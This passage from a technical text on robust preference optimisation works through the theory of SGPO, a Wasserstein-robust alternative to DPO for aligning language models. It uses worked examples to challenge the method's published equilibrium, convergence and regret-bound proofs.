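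Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In a version with specific numbers, a feature x is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The model predicts that the outcome is 1 with probability 0.5 + θx, while the true probability is 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.25θx. Training minimises the squared error. On the data produced by θ, the best-fitting parameter is 0.2 + 0.25θ, so repeated retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and so on, approaching the stable point of about 0.267.

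The optimal point is θ = 0.4. At x = +1, this model predicts 90%, but the true frequency when it is deployed is 80%. The stable model predicts 77%, which matches the true frequency when that model is deployed. The optimal model still has the lower squared error, 0.170 against 0.179, because its exaggerated predictions make the outcomes more predictable. Retraining does not account for this effect because it holds the data fixed, just as the leader in the opening example held y fixed.

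Whether retraining converges depends on three constants. Let a limit how far the data distribution moves, in Wasserstein distance, per unit change in θ. Let b limit how fast the objective's gradient changes with the data, and let γ be the objective's minimum curvature in θ. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most

ab/γ.

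If this factor is below one, retraining is a contraction and converges to a single stable point. In the coin example the factor is 0.25. If the factor is one or more, retraining can fail. For example, if the outcome is 1 when the prediction θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise, the data jump at ½, so no finite a exists. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1, and there is no stable point.

They also bound the distance between any stable point and any optimal point by

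2ac/γ,

where c limits how fast the objective changes with the data. For the coin, the bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.13.

A stable point can be close to the best model and still perform badly, and the bound on that distance can be too wide to help. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the worst model available, even when retraining converges. In a simple case, the payoff is zθ − θ²/2, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the data react as z = 0.8θ. The best θ for fixed data is z, so each retraining round multiplies θ by 0.8, and θ converges to 0. But a model's payoff on the data it produces is 0.8θ² − θ²/2 = 0.3θ², which is lowest at 0. The distance bound here is 1.6, which excludes no models because every allowed θ is within 1 of 0.

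Stronger reactions make even stable points hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete once the factor ab/γ exceeds one by a small amount proportional to the allowed error. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this obstacle by randomising over several models. In a stable mixture, no single model would do better than the mixture on the pooled data that the mixture produces. In the threshold example, an equal mixture of θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.499 is nearly stable.

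Farina and Perdomo find such mixtures however the data react, if the training loss is convex. The number of models they have to deploy is roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the required precision. If ab/γ is at most one, averaging the parameters of their mixture gives a single stable model. Neither the convexity assumption nor the number of deployments is realistic for a language model with billions of parameters.

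The other players may also take time to react. In *Finite-Time Convergence Rates in Stochastic Stackelberg Games with Smooth Algorithmic Agents*, Frankel, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) study a leader whose followers are still learning and whose objectives the leader may not know. Each change by the leader causes drift in the equilibrium that the followers are approaching, and the followers' learning adds noise. They separate the drift and noise from the followers' ordinary optimisation error, design leader updates that limit the drift relative to the noise, and give finite-time bounds on how well the players track the equilibrium.

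A follower that adapts faster lags less behind its best response but picks up more noise. Suppose the best response moves by d per step, and the follower closes a tenth of the gap each time, using measurements with noise variance v. Its lag settles at 10d, and noise adds a variance of about 0.05v. Closing half the gap cuts the lag to 2d but raises the variance to 0.33v. A slower leader reduces d, so the follower can average out more noise without falling further behind.

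### Describing the adversary by its shifts

In the opening example, a change of variables removes the coupling. If the follower instead chooses a shift s between −ε and ε, with y = x + s, the payoff becomes x + s and the follower's set no longer depends on x. The best response is s = −ε, and differentiating at fixed s gives the correct slope, 1. V is unchanged because the follower can still reach the same values of y. The leader now holds the follower's displacement fixed instead of its position.

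More generally, suppose that a smooth map y = T(x, s), with s in a fixed, closed and bounded set, produces exactly the allowed moves. If the best s is unique, Danskin's theorem gives

V′(x) = J_x + J_y · T_x

for single numbers, evaluated at that s. The last term does the work of the multiplier. For the payoff y − x² with y between x and 1, one can write y = x + s(1 − x) and let s run from 0 to 1. The follower picks s = 0, and the slope is 1 − 2x, as before. The order of moves no longer matters either. Both orders give ¼, because a follower that commits to s no longer restricts the leader.

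The same substitution would fix retraining. Putting z = 0.8θ into the payoff gives 0.3θ², whose slope points away from the worst model. But this requires knowing how the data change with the model. Developers who define an adversary know its allowed moves, but they would have to estimate how real users react.

For an adversary that perturbs a dataset, let m₁(θ), …, m_N(θ) be the margins of N comparisons and f the payoff from one margin. A Wasserstein ball around these margins moves whenever θ changes. Instead of a new distribution, let the adversary choose shifts s₁, …, s_N whose average absolute size is at most ε. The payoff is then

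(1/N) Σ f(mᵢ(θ) + sᵢ),

and its gradient at fixed shifts is (1/N) Σ f′(mᵢ(θ) + sᵢ)∇mᵢ(θ). Holding the shifted margins themselves fixed would give a gradient of zero. The full ball also lets the adversary split one comparison's probability mass among several shifts. In that case each comparison gets a distribution of shifts, and the same budget limits their average size.

Some constraints have no convenient description of this kind. Cao and colleagues replace them with a penalty, so that the follower may break the constraint at a cost. In the opening example, the follower would minimise

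y + (ρ/2) · max(0, x − ε − y)²

over a fixed, wide range of y. Its best response overshoots the old limit by 1/ρ. At that point the penalty's slope in x is ρ · (1/ρ) = 1, which supplies the missing multiplier. Cao and colleagues add a small quadratic term that makes the best response unique, then gradually strengthen the penalty and weaken the added term. On their example with the false stationary point, this method reached the true solution from every starting point they tested.

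## A policy against a worst-case preference distribution: equilibrium and convergence in SGPO

The two versions of SGPO place the adversary's Wasserstein ball in different spaces. *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, February 2025) puts the ball around the preference data. The later version, published at NeurIPS, puts it around the policy's margins, so the ball moves whenever the policy changes.

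Both versions state one theorem that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists under regularity conditions and another that training converges to it linearly. The convergence proof fails in both versions, and in the later one existence also fails unless the margins are bounded. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public review, correction or newer version that addresses these proofs, so the objections below are original. They rest on calculations that a reader can repeat.

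### A ball around the data and a ball around the margins

In the February version, P̂ is the distribution of the comparisons (x, y⁺, y⁻) in the dataset, and the leader solves

max over θ of min over P of E_P[ log σ(m_θ(x, y⁺, y⁻)) ], with P within distance ε of P̂.

The set of distributions the follower can choose from does not depend on θ, so Danskin's formula applies wherever the best response is unique. A Wasserstein distance between datasets requires a distance between individual comparisons, and text has no obvious one. The simplest choice is to set the distance between any two different comparisons to 1, which lets the adversary replace up to a share ε of the data.

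Suppose every annotator prefers y⁺ in a single comparison, and the adversary's only alternative is the reversed label. With ε = 0.1, it reverses a tenth of the labels whenever the margin m is positive, and

V(m) = log σ(m) − 0.1m,

which peaks at m = log 9, about 2.20. Plain DPO would raise m forever. This adversary stops it.

The later version first reduces each comparison to its margin. Let P̂_θ be the distribution of the N margins under the current policy. The leader solves

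max over θ of min over P of E_{ξ∼P}[ log σ(ξ) ], with P within distance ε of P̂_θ.

Here the adversary chooses the number ξ, and θ appears only in the centre of the ball. This kind of coupling needs a multiplier term or a description by shifts.

Using margins removes the need for a metric on text, since the distance between two margins is just their difference. A smaller ball also suffices to cover sampling error. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) gives a radius at which the ball around N samples contains the true distribution with a chosen probability, if that distribution has light tails. For large N, the radius shrinks like N^(−1/d) when the data have d > 2 dimensions, and like N^(−1/2) when they are single numbers. Halving the radius therefore takes four times as many margins, but 2¹⁰⁰ times as many samples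 of 100-dimensional data. The result holds for a policy fixed in advance, because once training has used the comparisons, their margins no longer behave like fresh samples.

The drawback is that ε no longer has a fixed meaning, because reversing a label uses up more of ε when the label's margin is larger. With ε = 0.25, an adversary can reverse a quarter of the labels when every margin is 0.5, but only 2.5% when every margin is 5. A policy can therefore make its labels harder to reverse by inflating its margins, which does nothing about the mistakes annotators make.

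If a change of distance 1 in the data changes the margin by at most K, then every distribution in the data ball of radius ε produces a margin distribution within Kε of P̂_θ. The later version's worst-case value at radius Kε is therefore a lower bound on the February version's worst-case value at radius ε. But K depends on the policy, and the margin ball includes margins that no actual pair of responses would produce.

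Both versions compute margins from one implied reward per response, so neither can represent cyclic preferences. Pásztor and colleagues classify SGPO as a method that still relies on a real-valued reward model.

### Does an equilibrium exist?

A Stackelberg equilibrium requires a best response for the follower and a policy that maximizes V. Both are easy to guarantee in the February version. If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many possible comparisons, and the ball is a fixed, closed and bounded set of lists of probabilities. If the parameters also stay in a closed and bounded set, and the margins change continuously with them, the general existence result for continuous payoffs applies.

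A Nash equilibrium requires further conditions. *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) gives regularity conditions under which robust problems with a fixed reference distribution have one. For a log-linear policy whose parameters lie in a closed, bounded and convex set, the minimax theorem shows that an equilibrium exists, but this argument does not cover transformers.

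In the later version, the trouble is the follower's best response. Margins can be any real number, and the adversary gains by sending a little probability mass very far away. Write ℓ(ξ) = −log σ(ξ) for the DPO loss at margin ξ. The paper's Lemma 3.1, for which Chu and colleagues cite Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, leads to an exact value. In their dual formula, the worst-case average loss equals

inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + (1/N) Σᵢ sup over ξ of [ ℓ(ξ) − λ|ξ − mᵢ| ] }.

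The multiplier λ acts as a price per unit of movement. As ξ falls, the loss rises by less than 1 per unit, but the rate gets arbitrarily close to 1. At any price below 1, the adversary can make an unlimited profit by sending a margin towards minus infinity. At a price of 1 or more, no move pays, and the best ξ is the original margin mᵢ. The lowest total is therefore at λ = 1, which gives

V(θ) = J_DPO(θ) − ε.

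Because the constant is the same for every policy, subtracting it changes neither the gradient nor the maximisers. The robust problem and ordinary DPO therefore have the same solutions, however large ε is. With clean labels and an unrestricted margin, neither problem has a solution.

No distribution actually attains this value. Suppose all margins are 0 and ε = 0.25. The DPO objective is −0.693, so the formula gives −0.943. The adversary can approach it by sending a share ε/n of the mass a distance n downwards:

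| Share of the mass moved | Distance | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | −0.826 |
| 25% | 1 | −0.848 |
| 2.5% | 10 | −0.926 |
| 0.25% | 100 | −0.941 |

The rows continue indefinitely, each improving on the one before. A move of length s always lowers log σ by less than s, so an adversary with budget ε lowers the average by less than ε. The adversary, as the follower, therefore has no best response to any policy, and no Stackelberg equilibrium exists on the unbounded line.

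The standard existence argument, that a continuous function on a compact set has a minimum, fails here because the payoff is not continuous under weak convergence. The ball is weakly compact under mild conditions that the line satisfies, as Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2020) prove in *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls*. The distributions in the table converge weakly to the original distribution, which has all margins at 0, because the share that moves shrinks to zero. Their payoffs converge to −0.943, while the payoff of the limit is −0.693.

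Yue and colleagues also show that when the ball limits the average of the p-th power of the distance, a worst case exists if the loss grows more slowly than that power. SGPO has p = 1 and a loss that grows linearly, so it narrowly fails this sufficient condition. A worst case can still exist under linear growth, but it does not always. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, give an example with the same pattern, in which a vanishing share of the mass moves ever farther and no distribution attains the limiting value.

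### Giving the adversary a best response

Restricting the margins to a bounded window ensures that a best response exists again, because the mass can no longer move arbitrarily far. In an example with two comparisons at margins 2 and 0, a window from −1 to 3, and ε = 0.25, the average loss without an adversary is 0.410.

The loss is convex in the margin, so any mass that moves should go all the way to −1. Moving mass there from 0 raises its loss by 0.620 over a distance of 1, while moving it from 2 raises its loss by 1.186 over a distance of 3, or only 0.395 per unit. The adversary therefore uses its whole budget on the harder comparison, moving half of that comparison's mass (a quarter of the total) from 0 to −1. This raises the average loss to 0.565.

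The worst-case distribution has mass at 2, 0 and −1. This fits a general result of Yue and colleagues, who prove that under their growth condition, some worst-case distribution for N data points has mass at no more than N + 1 points.

To train the policy, we need the slope of this worst-case loss in each margin. Raising the harder comparison's margin lowers the loss of the mass that stayed put at a rate of 0.5. For the mass at −1, it lengthens the trip from the original margin, and each extra unit of distance costs the adversary the multiplier, λ = 0.620. The two halves together give

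0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.620 = 0.280,

compared with 0.250 in ordinary DPO. The harder comparison's gradient grows by about 12%, and the easier one's doesn't change.

Holding the shift fixed gives the right gradient when the allowed shifts don't depend on the policy. Here, holding it at −1 would give a gradient of 0.308, which is too high because the edge of the window stays in place when the margin moves.

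The width of the window matters as much as ε. Keeping everything else the same and lowering only the bottom edge gives:

| Bottom of the window | Share of the mass moved | Worst-case loss | Increase in the harder comparison's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 0.565 | 12.0% |
| −3 | 8.3% | 0.606 | 9.5% |
| −10 | 2.5% | 0.643 | 4.3% |
| −100 | 0.25% | 0.658 | 0.5% |
| None | No worst case | 0.660 (limit) | 0% |

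As the window widens, the adversary does more damage but has less influence on training. A developer who looks only at the worst-case loss would conclude that a wide window makes training more robust, although it barely changes the policy.

If the window is narrow, clipping can treat a margin of −2 as −1, and that comparison then contributes no gradient even though the policy ranks it badly. The bottom of the window therefore has to lie below the margins that occur during training. Clipping also does not reproduce the useful stopping behaviour of the February version. With clean labels, raising the margin always lowers the worst-case loss, so training pushes the margin to the top of the window.

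Another repair keeps the whole line but uses ε to limit the root-mean-square distance instead of the average distance. A linearly growing loss then satisfies the condition of Yue and colleagues, so a worst case exists. If all margins are 0 and ε = 0.25, the adversary does best by lowering every margin by 0.25. The slope of the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.562, again about 12%, and the result does not depend on a window. The adversary no longer gains by moving a tiny share of the distribution very far, because the limit applies to squared distance while the loss grows only linearly with distance.

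### The February convergence proof

The proof in the February version uses gradient ascent. It assumes Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change, and concludes from this that the update is a contraction if the step is small enough.

A linear function is a counterexample. If V(θ) = θ, the gradient is 1 everywhere, so V and its gradient are both Lipschitz. The update is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η. Two runs that start at 0 and 1 stay 1 apart whatever the step size, whereas a contraction would bring them together.

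The argument lacks a lower bound on curvature, such as the strong concavity that made gradient ascent on a single objective a contraction.

If J(θ, P) is μ-strongly concave in θ for every P in a fixed ball, then so is V, its minimum over P. But V can still have kinks, and gradient ascent with a fixed step size may jump back and forth across one, as happened when the opponent could flip 25% or 75% of the labels. So even with strong concavity, the argument needs either a smooth V or a different update.

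The procedure in the February version has a further problem, because it recentres the ball each round. By the triangle inequality, an adversary that can move ε from its previous position can be Tε from the data after T rounds. In the example with one comparison and clean labels, let the adversary reverse another tenth of the labels in each round, and let the policy maximise the worst case exactly:

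| Round | Labels reversed | Policy's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.20 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.39 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 50% | 0 |

By the fifth round, the policy is back at the reference, although every annotator gave the same answer. The theorem's equilibrium is for a ball centred on the data, so a run that moves the ball need not approach that equilibrium. Keeping the centre at P̂ throughout avoids this problem.

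### The later convergence proof

The later proof replaces the gradient step with a proximal step. The leader maximises the follower's minimum, minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy πₜ. In outline, equation (8) of the paper maximises over π

min over P of E_{ξ∼P}[ log σ(ξ) ] − (c/2)‖π − πₜ‖²,

where P ranges over the ball around the margins of πₜ. We write c for the strength of the penalty here, to keep it apart from the multiplier λ.

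The new policy π does not appear in the minimum, because the payoff depends only on the margins that the adversary chooses and the ball depends only on the old policy. The leader can therefore influence only the penalty, which is smallest when π = πₜ. As written, the update returns the old policy, and a run that starts at the reference stays there. The leader's minimum has to use the ball around the new policy's margins instead.

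Even with that correction, the proof wrongly assumes that a small change in the follower's minimum value implies a small change in the follower's choice. For example, if the follower chooses y between −1 and 1 to minimise xy, it chooses y = −1 at x = 0.001 and y = 1 at x = −0.001. The minimum value is −0.001 both times, but the choices are at opposite ends of the interval.

Something similar happens in SGPO with a window. Suppose two comparisons both have margin 0 and the rest of the example is unchanged. The adversary attacks whichever margin is lower, so an arbitrarily small change in the policy can redirect the whole attack from one comparison to the other. V has a kink at this point, since raising one of the margins by a small h lowers the average loss by 0.25h, while lowering it by h raises the loss by 0.28h.

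A strongly convex penalty on the follower would close this gap by limiting how far its best response can move, as in the two-timescale analysis of Lin and colleagues.

The last problem is that the proof leaves out the proximal penalty's pull towards the old policy when it bounds the distance to the equilibrium. This makes a strong penalty look better than it is. A very strong penalty makes every step tiny, so the factor multiplying the distance at each step should approach 1, but in the proof's bound it approaches 0.

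A small game makes the size of this error visible. Let the payoff be

J(x, y) = −x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2.

It is strongly concave for the leader and strongly convex for the follower, and the solution is x = y = 0. The follower's best response is y = −2x. Let it best-respond exactly to the leader's current xₜ, and let the leader then take a proximal step with that y held fixed. Setting the slope of J(x, y) − (c/2)(x − xₜ)² to zero gives

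xₜ₊₁ = (c·xₜ + 2y)/(c + 1) = (c − 4)/(c + 1) · xₜ.

The term c·xₜ pulls the update towards the old position. The factor lies between −1 and 1 only if c is greater than 1.5, so these updates diverge when the penalty is too weak, even though the game is very well behaved.

Leaving out the pull gives a supposed bound of 4/(c + 1). Keeping it but looking only at the sizes of the terms gives (c + 4)/(c + 1). The next table compares both with the actual factor.

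| Penalty c | Actual factor | Bound without the pull | Bound from sizes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| 99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.03 |

At c = 9 and c = 99, the bound without the pull is below the actual factor, so it is false. At c = 99, it implies that one step removes 96% of the distance, but the step removes 5%. The bound from sizes alone is true but never falls below 1, so it cannot be used to prove convergence for any c.

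### What a sound proof can use

The actual factor is smaller than the bound based only on sizes because the follower's response y has the opposite sign to x, which pushes the leader back towards zero. Lipschitz constants measure how strongly each player reacts to the other, but not in which direction. If the follower responded with y = +2x instead, its reaction would have the same size, but the factor would be (c + 4)/(c + 1), which exceeds 1 for every c.

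The same signs help when both players take gradient steps at once. In this game, the updates are

x′ = (1 − η)x + 2ηy,  y′ = (1 − η)y − 2ηx.

As in the regularised xy game, the products of x and y cancel when we add the squares, so each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η)² + 4η². This factor is below 1 for any step size under 0.4. If both players wanted to raise the term 2xy, the second update would contain + 2ηx and the products would not cancel. Starting from x = y, both values would then grow by a factor of 1 + η at every step.

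More generally, suppose J is strongly concave in the leader's variables and strongly convex in the follower's, each with curvature at least μ, and the players choose from separate, fixed convex sets. If the players' combined gradient is L-Lipschitz, a simultaneous gradient step of size η multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by at most 1 − 2ημ + η²L², which is a contraction for any positive η below 2μ/L². The February version could meet these conditions if it used a ball that stays centred on the data, a log-linear policy on a bounded convex set of parameters, feature differences that span every direction, and a strongly convex penalty on the follower.

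A proximal step on V gives an even simpler argument, which tolerates kinks. Let θ* maximise V, and let θₜ₊₁ maximise

V(θ) − (c/2)‖θ − θₜ‖².

This time the follower's reply adjusts to every θ that the leader considers. If no limit on the parameters binds, c(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ) is a generalised slope of V at θₜ₊₁. Strong concavity with curvature μ then implies

c(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)·(θ* − θₜ₊₁) ≥ μ‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖².

Rearranging gives

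(c + μ)‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² ≤ c(θₜ − θ*)·(θₜ₊₁ − θ*),

and hence

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖ ≤ c/(c + μ) · ‖θₜ − θ*‖.

The same bound holds if the parameters are confined to a closed convex set. Each update still penalizes moving away from the old policy, so the factor approaches 1 as c grows. In the small game, V(x) = −5x²/2, so μ = 5 and each step multiplies x by exactly c/(c + 5). This converges for every positive c, including values below 1.5, where the leader diverges if it holds the follower's reply fixed.

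For the later version of SGPO on the unbounded line, V is the DPO objective minus a constant, so its strong concavity is no harder to establish than that of the DPO objective. If the policy is log-linear, the parameters are bounded and the feature differences span every direction, the leader's problem has one solution and proximal steps converge to it linearly. But that solution is the same as DPO's, and the game still has no equilibrium because the follower has no best response.

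The root-mean-square ball gives a better result because we can describe its adversary by shifts whose allowed set does not depend on θ. For any fixed choice of shifts, the objective of a log-linear policy is concave in θ. Under the same conditions on the parameters and features, it is strongly concave with the same μ for every allowed choice, because the budget keeps most of each comparison's mass from moving far. V is therefore strongly concave too, and proximal steps on V converge linearly to the equilibrium policy. This adversary also has a best response and does change the training gradient. The same argument does not work for a fixed window on the margins, because the shifts that keep a margin inside the window depend on the policy.

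As with DPO, the constant μ may be very small. The argument also assumes that each round solves the proximal problem exactly, including the follower's part. It does not carry over to transformers, for which a proximal penalty can make each round's problem easier but does not turn a stationary point of V into a global maximum.

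## What SGPO's regret bound guarantees, compared with DPO

Knowing that a run converges to the robust policy doesn't tell us how good that policy is. Chu and colleagues measure this by regret, the gap between a policy's payoff on a distribution and the best payoff any allowed policy could get on it.

Let L be an upper limit on how fast any allowed policy's payoff changes as the data distribution moves, and let δ be the distance from the training data to the distribution on which the policy is judged. According to Theorems 2.4 to 2.6 of the SGPO paper, SGPO's regret is at most 2Lε on every distribution in the ball of radius ε, while DPO's regret grows at least linearly with δ. Corollary 2.7 divides one bound by the other to support the claim that, for δ above 2ε, DPO's regret exceeds SGPO's by a factor that grows with δ/ε.

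The bound on SGPO's regret is correct for a ball around the data, although its proof needs a repair. But DPO satisfies the same bound, and the lower bound on DPO's regret does not hold in general.

### A corrected proof for SGPO

Suppose that moving one comparison a distance d changes log σ(m) by at most Ld, whichever allowed policy computes the margin m. Moving a whole distribution then changes the average by at most L times the average distance moved, so

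|J(π, P) − J(π, Q)| ≤ L · W(P, Q),

where W is the Wasserstein distance.

The published proof compares the robust policy with other policies on the original data P̂ and assumes that the robust policy does best there, which is usually false. In the earlier example of one comparison with clean labels and an adversary that could reverse a tenth of them, the robust policy stopped at a margin of 2.20, but larger margins did better on P̂.

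Comparing worst-case values avoids the assumption. Let π_R be the policy with the highest worst-case value V, let P be any distribution in the ball, and let π_P be the best policy on P. Then

J(π_R, P) ≥ V(π_R) ≥ V(π_P) ≥ J(π_P, P) − 2Lε.

The first inequality holds because V is a minimum over a ball that contains P, and the second because π_R maximises V. The third holds because π_P's worst distribution also lies in the ball and is therefore at most 2ε from P.

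The bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose any two different comparisons are a distance of 1 apart and the policy keeps its margins between −4 and 4. Reversing a label at margin 4 lowers log σ(m) by 4, so L = 4, and with ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.8. The reference policy, whose margins are all zero, scores −0.693 on any data, and no policy scores above 0. Its regret is therefore at most 0.693, which is below the bound even without training.

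### DPO satisfies the same bound

Let π_D be the policy that DPO finds, the best one on P̂. For any P at distance δ from P̂,

J(π_D, P) ≥ J(π_D, P̂) − Lδ ≥ J(π_P, P̂) − Lδ ≥ J(π_P, P) − 2Lδ.

The outer steps follow from the Lipschitz inequality, and the middle step holds because π_D is best on P̂. Inside the ball, δ is at most ε, so DPO's regret is at most 2Lε, which is the same bound as SGPO's.

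For small shifts, DPO's bound is tighter. Going through P̂ in the SGPO proof gives a bound of L(ε + δ) for δ up to ε, which is never less than DPO's 2Lδ. With no shift, DPO's regret is zero, whereas SGPO's can be as large as Lε because its policy was optimized for a shift that didn't happen.

DPO's worst-case value cannot be far behind either:

V(π_D) ≥ J(π_D, P̂) − Lε ≥ J(π_R, P̂) − Lε ≥ V(π_R) − Lε.

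So robust training can improve the worst case by at most Lε.

These are only upper bounds, and the regrets themselves may differ. In the one-comparison example with margins capped at 4, DPO's margin reaches the cap, while SGPO's margin with ε = 0.1 stops at 2.20. The table gives the regret of each method when different shares of the labels are reversed. With this measure of distance, that share equals δ.

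| Labels reversed | DPO's regret | SGPO's regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.087 |
| 5% | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| 10% | 0.093 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.607 | 0.154 |

Within the ball, up to 10%, the largest regrets are nearly equal, 0.093 for DPO and 0.087 for SGPO, but they occur at opposite ends of that range. Which method has the lower figure also depends on the cap. If the cap is 3 instead of 4, DPO's largest regret in the ball falls to 0.024 and SGPO's to 0.057.

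At 30%, well outside the ball, SGPO does much better than DPO. The shift goes further in the direction that the adversary prepared the policy for, and DPO's large margin gives it a high loss on every reversed label. The corollary's claimed advantage does occur here, but this example doesn't show that it always occurs.

### Why the lower bound fails

The corollary applies only when δ is above 2ε, but the bound of 2Lε on SGPO's regret holds only up to ε. Outside the ball, SGPO's bound grows too. To see this, move P̂ a share ε/δ of the way towards P, by mixing the two distributions. The mixture lies on the edge of the ball, where the payoff of π_R is at least V(π_R), and it is a distance δ − ε from P. Hence

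J(π_R, P) ≥ V(π_R) − L(δ − ε) ≥ J(π_P, P̂) − Lδ ≥ J(π_P, P) − 2Lδ.

Outside the ball, this argument gives SGPO a regret bound of 2Lδ, the same as for DPO. The corollary's ratio compares DPO's regret after a large shift with a bound on SGPO's regret after a small shift.

The lower bound on DPO's regret also fails on its own. If only one policy is allowed, it is the best available policy on every distribution, so its regret is zero however far the data move. A general lower bound that grows with δ would have to be positive here.

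Larger classes also provide counterexamples. If a policy can set the margins of two cleanly labeled comparisons independently, up to a cap of 4, DPO raises both margins to 4 whatever their weights in the data. Changing the weights from 50/50 to 90/10 moves the distribution a distance of 0.4, but DPO's policy is still the best one.

Lipschitz continuity alone cannot prove a lower bound on regret, because L limits how much payoffs can change but doesn't force them to change. A lower bound requires showing that some other policy does better after the shift. The later version adds a stability assumption to its proof, but stability also only limits change. A class with one policy is as stable as possible, yet it contains no other policy that could do better.

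Regret has a more basic problem in the later version, because the payoff is the same for every policy once the distribution P of margins is fixed. Regret, the best policy's payoff minus another policy's, is therefore always zero, even for a policy that prefers every rejected response. Taken literally, the upper bound for SGPO is true but uninformative, and any positive lower bound for DPO is false.

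Regret makes sense again if P is a distribution over comparisons and each policy computes its own margins on them. The data-space proof for SGPO does not apply directly, because the later version maximises a different worst-case value. On the unbounded line, as shown earlier, this value has the same maximisers as DPO's objective, so DPO's bound applies to them.

### When robustness pays

Robust training can exploit differences in how sensitive policies are to a shift. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) proves that an adversary with radius ε raises the average loss by at most ε times the loss's Lipschitz constant, and gives conditions under which the adversary achieves the full increase. One condition is that some of the data lie where the loss's steepest possible change begins. The one-comparison example meets this condition, and a policy with margin m loses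 exactly εm.

Let policy A score −0.50 on the training data with a sensitivity of 1, and policy B score −0.52 with a sensitivity of 0.2. If the adversary achieves the full loss against both, their worst-case values are:

| Radius ε | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | −0.520 |
| 0.025 | −0.525 | −0.525 |
| 0.1 | −0.600 | −0.540 |

DPO chooses A at every radius ε because it optimizes only for the training data. Robust training switches to B once ε exceeds 0.025, which is the difference in score divided by the difference in sensitivity. At ε = 0.1, switching worsens the score on the training data by 0.02 and improves the worst-case score by 0.06. In general, this improvement can be at most Lε, which is 0.1 here.

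The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes the connection as Lipschitz regularisation, because the adversary acts much like a penalty on losses that vary strongly with the data. It also notes that the Lipschitz constant of a general loss is hard to compute. This rules out simply adding the constant to a transformer's training objective.

When the ball is around the margins, and the margins can take any real value, the worst-case value is the DPO objective minus ε. Every policy then has a sensitivity of 1, so A and B no longer differ in sensitivity. At ε = 0.1, A's worst-case value is −0.60 and B's is −0.62, so the robust choice is A again.

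The same thing happens with actual margins in the one-comparison example. When the adversary reverses a tenth of the labels, a margin of 2.20 has a better worst-case value (−0.325) than a margin of 4 (−0.418). With a margin ball of radius 0.1, the margin of 4 is better, at −0.118 compared with −0.205.

*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* already contains the general result. The robust problem and the ordinary one have the same solutions at every radius if the loss is convex in the uncertain quantity, its steepness is the same for every decision, and the uncertain quantity can be any real vector. The paper's example is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing demand. The paper suggests that this equivalence may be why ordinary solutions to such problems do surprisingly well on new data.

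### A better worst case can mean more regret

The two policies also show that worst-case value and worst-case regret can favour different choices. Suppose each possible shift is described by a single number s between −0.1 and 0.1, and that A scores −0.50 + s and B scores −0.52 + 0.2s.

| | s = −0.1 | s = 0.1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | −0.60 | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| **Policy B** | −0.54 | −0.50 | 0.10 |

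B has the better worst case but a higher maximum regret than A, because it gains little when the data turn out favourable. A developer who wants low regret should therefore choose A, the policy that DPO finds, rather than maximise V as SGPO does.

Statisticians have studied this conflict in other problems. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Agarwal and Zhang that maximising worst-case performance can increase regret when even the best available decision does worse on some distributions than on others. In the table, the best policy gets −0.54 at s = −0.1 and −0.40 at s = 0.1. A worst-case objective therefore concentrates on s = −0.1, although B's largest shortfall occurs at s = 0.1.

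*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) minimises the largest regret directly. It uses the same kind of regret as SGPO, which compares a policy with the best single policy for the whole distribution. The paper reports substantially lower regret than the worst-case approach, and the two methods differ much less in worst-case performance. Regret can also be defined by comparing a policy with the best decision for each sample separately. For DPO with unlimited margins, that benchmark is always zero, because some margin fits any single label perfectly. Regret is then just the DPO loss, so minimising its worst case is the same as maximising V.

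Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the idea to RLHF, where the uncertain object is the reward function. Suppose the reward model gives two responses scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and the true scores may differ from these by 0.5 in total. Their formulas give:

| Objective | Probability of the higher-scoring response | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
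|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

The policy with the best worst-case reward splits its probability evenly between the two responses, as it would for any two scores less than 0.5 apart, regardless of which is higher. It has more regret than a policy that maximises the reward model's scores as if they were exact. The policy that minimises regret also gives both responses some probability, but it gives more to the one with the higher score.

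### Convergence, worst-case value and real users

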